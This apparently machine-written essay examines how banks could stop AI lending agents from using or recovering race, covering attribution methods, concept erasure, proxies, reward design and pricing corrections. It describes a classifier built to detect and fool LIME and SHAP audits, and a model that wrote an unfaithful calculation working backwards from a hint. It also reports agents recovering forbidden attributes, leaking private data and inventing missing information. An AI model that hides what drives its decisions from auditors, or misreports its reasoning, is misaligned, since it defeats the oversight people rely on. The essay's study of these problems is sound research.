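An examiner can calculate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction instead of asking the model for its reasons. LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods, do this by altering a case and seeing how the prediction changes. LIME makes many small random changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP replaces different sets of features with values from background data and calculates each feature's average contribution.

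Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can fool both explanation methods. Using records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a classifier that rated every Black defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk. The altered cases that LIME and SHAP create often look unlike real records, so the researchers trained a second classifier to recognise them. The combined system used race for real defendants and an irrelevant feature for altered cases. The LIME and SHAP explanations then pointed to the irrelevant feature instead of race.

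This attack takes deliberate effort, so it matters most when a regulator is examining a company that wants to deceive it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence. A more common problem is that an accurate attribution shows which features matter but not why. If an agent approves applicants with both flags off, SHAP will correctly attribute its decisions entirely to the flags, but the bank cannot learn from this that the flags predict default only because they reveal group.

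Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, adds a comparison between groups. An examiner calculates attributions for many people and trains a classifier to predict each person's group from those attributions. If the classifier does better than chance, the model's decisions for the two groups depend on different features, or on the same features to different degrees.

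This would expose the agent that relies on the flags, but it would also implicate a lender that relied only on income in a population where one group earns more, because income would contribute differently in each group. It would miss the concealed postcode rule. Under that rule, SHAP gives postcode and interest +0.25 each for every offer and −0.25 each for every refusal, whether the person is Black or white. The attributions therefore reveal nothing about race, although the program tests for it directly.

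### From reading a variable to erasing it

An examiner with access to a model's weights can train a probe to read race from its activations. But as the debate over chest X-rays showed, a successful probe does not prove that the model uses race, because its decisions may not depend on the activations the probe reads.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests more directly whether a model uses a variable. The examiner erases the variable from the activations, lets the model continue and checks whether its behaviour changes. As a control, the examiner also removes the same number of random directions, because any damage to the activations might change a decision. The test depends on the erasure removing the variable completely and leaving everything else intact.

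Iterative nullspace projection was an early way to erase a variable. The examiner trains a linear probe to predict the variable, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe does better than guessing. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a later method, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the variable and an opposing edit to prevent the recovery.

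*LEACE* (2023) replaced these procedures with a single formula. If X′ is the edited set of activations and Z the forbidden variable, LEACE ensures that

Cov(X′, Z) = 0

With two groups, LEACE edits the activations so that each has the same average in both. No linear classifier can then predict the group from the activations with a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. Among affine edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations. Fitting the edit requires examples with known labels, but applying it does not, so a bank could fit it on people whose race is known and apply it to applicants whose race is unknown.

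Karvonen and Marks used an edit closely related to LEACE on language models. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a single direction from the activations is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardised and uncorrelated with each other.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers. Suppose two activations are each either 1 or −1. They always have the same sign in the first group and opposite signs in the second, with each combination equally common. Both activations average zero in both groups, so LEACE leaves them unchanged. A linear classifier can do no better than chance, but multiplying the two activations always gives 1 in the first group and −1 in the second.

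This is the same exclusive-or pattern, inside the model. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erasure with nonlinear classifiers, because they may recover a variable that no linear classifier can predict. The paper also considers leaks among people who are alike in other ways. If the first activation in the example recorded income stability, the second would reveal the group of every applicant with a stable income, even to a linear classifier.

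Even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can rank members of one above members of the other more often than not. Suppose an activation is always 0 in the first group, and in the second is −1 for two-thirds of people and 2 for the rest. Both averages are 0, but a randomly chosen member of the first group has a higher value than a randomly chosen member of the second two-thirds of the time, so the activation has an AUC of 0.67.

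These gaps make amnesic probing harder to interpret. A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so the model can use information that a linear probe cannot read. If an agent's decisions stay the same after a linear erasure of race, the agent may have ignored race or used information about it that the erasure didn't remove.

A change in decisions is also ambiguous, because an agent that used only income could change its decisions after race was "erased". In the lending example, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second have stable incomes. An activation that recorded income stability would therefore have different averages in the two groups, and LEACE would have to remove that difference. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE, is designed to limit this damage by preserving the covariance between the activations and the outcome the model is meant to predict.

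The best evidence from current kinds of model combines erasure with a behavioural test, as Karvonen and Marks did with college names on résumés. They changed only the college, so income and other qualifications could not explain the original difference. The result is specific to that signal and those models.

Researchers can also trace the causes of a single answer. In one case that Barez and colleagues describe, Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that appeared to arrive at 4. Tracing the contributions of its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value that would produce 4. A similar trace could show that a particular loan decision depended on race. If the trace found no such dependence, the agent could still have used race in other decisions.

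### An agent that can look again

The effect of erasing race from the agent's activations depends on when the bank does it. If the bank edits a stored representation of the applicant's file once, before the run, the agent regains the information when it opens the web page about the association of Black accountants.

An edit applied throughout the model, like the one Karvonen and Marks used, would keep removing race from the agent's activations while it read the new page, at least along the direction the researchers had identified. This offers more protection than cleaning the file, but it doesn't stop the agent from obtaining the page. It could therefore help enforce a ban on using race, but not a ban on recovering it.

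The edit also does not affect programs that run outside the model. An agent could write code that downloads a census table, combines it with surnames and addresses, and uses the result to train a scoring model. The inference about race would then take place in the scoring model. The bank could look for it there with Datta and colleagues' method if it kept the code and had data on race.

Information can also return to the agent in an unfamiliar form. The code might report that an applicant has a 0.83 probability of belonging to "segment 2". An edit fitted on ordinary descriptions of people of different races may not work on this label, even though it carries information about race. Even if the model never connected the segment with race, it could learn from past loans that people in segment 2 default more often, and decline them.

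No published study appears to have erased a variable from an agent's activations, given the agent tools that could recover it, and checked whether it came back. The simulated web described above could support such a test. The experimenter would run the agent with and without the edit. New linear and nonlinear probes, trained on the agent's activations after each tool call, could show when information about the group returned. Comparing the agent's decisions when the coin toss assigned the same applicant to different groups would show whether that information had any effect. The experimenter would also have to test any scoring model the agent built, because a proxy in that model could affect decisions without appearing in the agent's activations.

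## What makes an exclusion rule hold?

A bank can try to enforce its rule about race by instructing the agent, restricting what it can access, correcting its predictions, changing what it is rewarded for, or requiring equal results. Each remedy suits a particular reading of the rule, and some violate the rule under one reading to satisfy it under another.

| Remedy | Reading it can secure | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
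|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the agent | None reliably | The agent may search for race, infer it or use a proxy | Some refused or unfinished work |
| Restrict access | Not supplied; not recovered, if nothing permitted reveals race | Permitted features act as proxies | Lost information |
| Use race in training to cancel its effect | Not used | Errors in the race data leave part of the effect | Collecting data on race |
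| Adjust a revealing feature | None fully | Features still reveal race in combination | Some accuracy, and data on race for training |
| Reward only permitted effects | Not used | A wrong causal diagram rewards a forbidden route | Establishing the diagram |
| Require equal outcomes | No difference to outcomes | The system may infer race in order to comply | Accuracy |

### Instructions alone

Telling an agent not to consider race takes almost no effort and can change its behaviour considerably. In InferLink, a ban on linking records prevented most identifications during ordinary analysis. But the privacy prompt in PrivacyPeek was much less effective, and the code-writing models that Bui and colleagues tested mostly complied only when the prompt listed the forbidden attributes by name. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between models. Under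 its strictest privacy policy, two DeepSeek models never put forbidden profile data into tool calls, while three Claude models put some in during 8 of 18 sessions.

Instructions seem to work best when the agent can easily recognise what is forbidden, such as a column labelled "race" or a request to match two records. A proxy such as postcode is harder to recognise. Karvonen and Marks also found that realistic details about an employer can undo an instruction's effect. So a bank should give the instruction, but it can't treat having given it as evidence that the agent complies.

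### Restricting access

The simplest restriction is a list of either banned or permitted sources. A list of banned sources covers only what somebody thought to ban, so every omission leaves a route open and may go unnoticed. A more capable agent will find more of these routes. A list of permitted sources closes unknown routes by default.

A permitted list may leave out something the agent needs or include something that reveals race. The bank will probably notice the first failure, because tasks go unfinished or predictions get worse. The second is as easy to miss as a gap in a ban, but the bank can look for it because the list is finite. If the permitted sources supply the same features for every applicant, the bank again has a fixed x and can run the proxy test that Ceccon and colleagues used.

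Prince and Schwarcz's remedies include a legal version of this, which would prohibit treating people differently on any ground the law has not approved. The Affordable Care Act already does this for individual health insurance in the United States, where premiums may vary only with age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covers a family. Location can still be a proxy for race, so even a list of four items needs checking. Lenders often sort variables less strictly. Sharma cites research in which practitioners described keeping "green and yellow and red lists for variables".

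A bank can also limit what each permitted source returns. In PrivacyPeek's laboratory case, a tool that returned only the two requested results would have left the agent no reason to open the whole record. A lending agent could likewise receive "employment confirmed" instead of the applicant's name and employer, which would also prevent the model from guessing race from the name. But the limited output has to include everything the task requires. When Cheong and colleagues left an item out of a summary, some agents opened more sensitive files and others invented the missing information.

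A separate program can check each tool call before it runs. Dong and colleagues argue that such a program should check whether the agent may use the tool and also whether each piece of information may go to that destination for that purpose. It could block a search that combines an applicant's surname with a census table, but it would not block a search to confirm a woman's job that happens to return her profile from an association of Black accountants.

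To deal with accidental discoveries, the bank could have a second model read the search results and answer only "Does she work where she says she does?" A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, but one bit is enough to reveal which of two groups she belongs to. The bank would therefore have to fix the questions in advance instead of letting the agent choose them.

None of this stops an agent from using permitted information as a proxy for a forbidden variable. An agent restricted to the neighbourhood and school flags would still predict a default rate of 10.6% for some applicants and 19.4% for others, purely because the flags correlate with group.

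### Using the variable to cancel its effect

In the lending example, the neighbourhood flag mattered only because the bank had deleted group membership. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed fitting the model with the forbidden variable included, so that proxies do not pick up its effect. The bank then makes predictions using the same average value of that variable for everyone.

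Lindholm and colleagues' discrimination-free price generalises the idea to any kind of model. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, name Pope and Sydnor's method as a forerunner. In the notation used earlier, the price is

μ*(X) = Σₐ E[Y | X, a] · P*(a)

This is the earlier equation for an ordinary prediction, but with a fixed weight for each group in place of P(a | X). The weight is usually the group's share of all customers. This change removes the guess about which group the individual belongs to.

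| Neighbourhood flag | Ordinary prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| On | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15% |
| Off | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% | 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15% |

Every applicant gets a corrected prediction of 15%, however many such flags the bank adds. But the correction keeps useful information. If differences in income stability explain the whole difference between the groups, the corrected predictions remain 5% for people with stable incomes and 30% for the others. The gap between the groups also remains, because the method prevents the forbidden variable from being used but doesn't equalise outcomes.

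With the correction, the bank in the example lends to nobody at 15% and loses the 0.16 per applicant that it could earn with two flags. In a simulated health insurance portfolio of 100,000 policies, Lindholm and colleagues found that simply dropping sex made the prices less accurate, and that removing the implicit guess about sex increased that loss of accuracy by another 25%.

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) defend methods of this kind, arguing that using race to cancel its effects is consistent with equal protection because nobody's prediction then depends on their race. They describe a mainstream view that using either race or its correlates in a predictive algorithm may be unconstitutional, and report that all commonly used algorithms leave race out. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, however, Ho and Xiang (2020) warn that courts will probably treat many fairness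 techniques as "algorithmic affirmative action", since the case law increasingly bars numerical weights for race whatever their purpose. It is also unsettled whether Regulation B's ban on race as a variable applies when a private lender uses race to fit a model and then averages it out.

### Collecting what the rule forbids

The practical objection is that the bank must collect the information it wants to exclude. The law limits asking about race, customers may not want to disclose it, and the bank could misuse the data. Lindholm and colleagues call the need for this information an apparent paradox.

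They reply that the insurer needs the protected attribute only for training, and only for some customers. They trained a neural network to predict claims separately for women and men, and to estimate a customer's sex where it wasn't recorded. When they hid the sex of 70% of customers, the error in this network's corrected prices rose by 31%, while the error more than tripled for a network that discarded every customer with missing data. The first network satisfies a ban on using sex, but it does so by inferring sex from age and smoking habits, which a ban on recovering the attribute forbids.

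In *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, Zhang, Liu and Shi (2025) propose that a trusted third party hold the sensitive data, with errors deliberately added. The insurer sends the third party the other features and the claims, and the third party trains the model. Suppose the sensitive data put a random one in four people in the wrong group. In the lending example, people labelled as the first group would default at a rate of 12.5%, and those labelled as the second at 17.5%. A third party that knows the error rate can calculate the true rates of 10% and 20% without being sure which group anyone belongs to. The paper also gives a method for when the error rate is unknown.

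Label errors matter if nobody corrects for them. Suppose 10% of people are mislabelled, and the errors are unrelated to the neighbourhood flag within each group. The flag then helps the model identify mislabelled people, so it keeps some of its influence. The supposedly neutral prediction is 16.4% with the flag on and 13.6% with it off, a gap almost half the original six points. A bank that estimates race from names and addresses would have this problem, probably in a more complicated form, because its errors would depend on neighbourhood.

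The method suits an agent that builds scoring models. The agent could propose features while a separate program, which alone holds the group data, fits each model and averages out group membership. If the program scored the corrected predictions, the two flags would not raise the score, so the agent would have no reason to keep them. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that reads web pages about each applicant, because the agent gathers different information each time, so the bank has no fixed set of features from which to estimate E[Y | X, a].

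### Adjusting a proxy

When a feature reveals too much about group membership, lenders usually delete it. Sharma proposes changing it instead. The length of someone's credit history can reveal their age, for instance, so a lender might cap it at a certain number of years. Sharma automates such changes with a program that computes a correction from each person's other features:

adjusted feature = original feature + g(other features)

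Training chooses the function g so that no range of the adjusted feature gives much information about group membership, and it penalizes large corrections. Training requires data on group membership, but running the finished program does not.

Sharma tested the method by predicting which Californians in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. The lowest levels of education revealed membership of the census category "some other race". The table shows what share of people in the most revealing range belonged to the group, and how much higher the model's AUC was with the feature than without it.

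| Version of the education feature | Group's share of the most revealing range | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.0102 |
| Small adjustment | 24% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16% | 0.0079 |
| Large adjustment | 14% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.0011 |
| Deleted | 11% | 0 |

The medium adjustment kept 77% of the gain and left the feature only slightly more revealing than omitting it. Random noise destroyed most of the gain and hid much less. In simulated data, the adjustment kept 68% to 90% of the gain from strongly predictive proxies. The census test is an easy one, though, because Sharma flagged education using a Bayes factor threshold of 3, and education would have passed unchanged at the threshold of 19 used in the simulations.

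The method also hides less than the table suggests. The correction is a function of the other features, which the scoring model still receives, so a flexible enough model could learn to subtract it and recover the original feature. Together, the features reveal as much about race as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method does not address combinations of features. Linear concept erasure can have a similar weakness. An agent with a search engine could also look up where the applicant went to school.

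### Changing what earns a reward

Another approach is to remove the agent's incentive to use the forbidden variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a method for agents that change something they should leave alone, such as a recommendation system that gets more clicks by altering its users' preferences. Designers draw a causal diagram and mark the sensitive part. They then reward the agent only for effects that do not pass through that part, by calculating what the reward would have been if the agent had not influenced it. The agent then has no incentive to change users' preferences, though it may still do so by accident.

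An exclusion rule is about what an agent learns, so the bank would have to adapt the method. It could reward the agent according to each applicant's corrected risk instead of whether that person repaid. In the lending example, approving any applicant would then earn 10 − 90 × 0.15 = −3.5, whatever their group. The value of the two flags would fall from 0.16 per applicant to zero, and knowing group membership would also be worth zero. Where income stability explains the difference in default rates, measuring it would still be worth 3.3.

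An exclusion rule based on a causal diagram works only if the diagram is right. Suppose the diagram shows that finances alone determine whether the bank records a default, but loan officers called in late loans sooner in Black neighbourhoods. The agent would still earn a reward for predicting how the officers treated people. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that loan records are not enough, in general, to determine which diagram is correct. People also have to decide which causal pathways are legitimate. Actuaries face the same choice with path-specific counterfactual fairness, which Zhang, Liu and Shi describe as separating a protected attribute's influence along different pathways.

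Removing the reward for using proxies may not stop a model from using them either. The language models that Wu and Xiao tested relied on proxies that predicted nothing. A bank that uses a general-purpose model would have to train it on the new objective and then test whether its behaviour had changed.

### Requiring equal outcomes

A bank can also require equal approval rates or equal error rates across groups, without restricting the agent's methods. An examiner can check this from the decisions and a record of each applicant's group. But the most accurate way to meet the requirement often involves recovering the forbidden variable.

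In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) tested language models whose internals are not public. They removed race and sex from census and criminal justice records, then asked the model to predict each person's group as well as the outcome. A small classifier used both predictions to make decisions that met a chosen fairness standard. Leaving out the group predictions gave a worse balance of accuracy and fairness in nearly all cases. One exception was a set of biographies, where the model's occupation predictions already revealed a person's sex with 88% accuracy, averaged over the two sexes.

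Some researchers hold that equal outcomes and proxy use are separate issues. Lindholm and colleagues imagine two insurers that both price on a feature that affects claims. The feature happens to correlate with a protected characteristic among the first insurer's customers but not among the second's. A rule that prices must be independent of the characteristic would restrict only the first insurer, although neither uses the feature as a proxy.

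Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, distinguish what a price reveals about a customer's group from how prices affect each group on average. In the lending example, the first group makes up two-thirds of the people with stable incomes and a quarter of the others. If a bank charges a different price for each of the two risk levels, the price therefore reveals something about the customer's group. To prevent that completely, the bank would have to treat everyone as a 15% risk. The first group's average predicted risk would then rise from 10% to 15%, and the second group's would fall from 20% to 15%.

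Hansen and colleagues prove that prices matching each person's risk must reveal a minimum amount of information, and that revealing less requires prices that depart from individual risk. They also show that two pricing schemes that reveal the same amount can require very different departures to achieve the same result for each group. A regulator who knows how much prices reveal therefore cannot infer how far they depart from individual risk, or vice versa.

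The strongest reason to regulate outcomes is that a rule against using race leaves the effects of earlier discrimination in place. An outcome rule can reduce those effects, but only by departing from the predicted risks.

### Letting buyers withhold the data

Customers could also use their own agents. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a shopping agent that uses its own account, pays with a single-use card and sends the goods to a parcel locker. The seller sees no name, home address or purchase history. The agent would therefore withhold the proxies for the buyer's race as well as race itself, leaving the seller nothing to infer it from.

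The protection fails if signals remain. Mukherjee and Chang mention device fingerprints, payment data, shipping addresses and links between sessions. The order itself can also be a signal, as with maternity clothes. Anonymity also makes any remaining discrimination hard to prove, because a court needs to know who the customers were to compare how the seller treated them.

Mukherjee and Chang also expect wealthy and technically skilled people to adopt such agents first, which would concentrate discrimination on everyone else. They suggest that governments provide or subsidize the agents. Sellers that profit from customer data may also refuse to deal with agents, and current law generally lets them.

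Borrowers cannot be fully anonymous, since banks must verify their identity and need their repayment history. A borrower's agent could still send only verified income and debts. But in the lending example, the 34% of applicants with both flags off would gain by disclosing this, because it would lower their predicted risk from 15% to 10.6% and get them a loan. The lender could then infer that applicants who stayed silent probably had at least one flag on, and their predicted risk would rise to 17.3%. Withholding the flags protects applicants only if the lender also ignores any that applicants volunteer.
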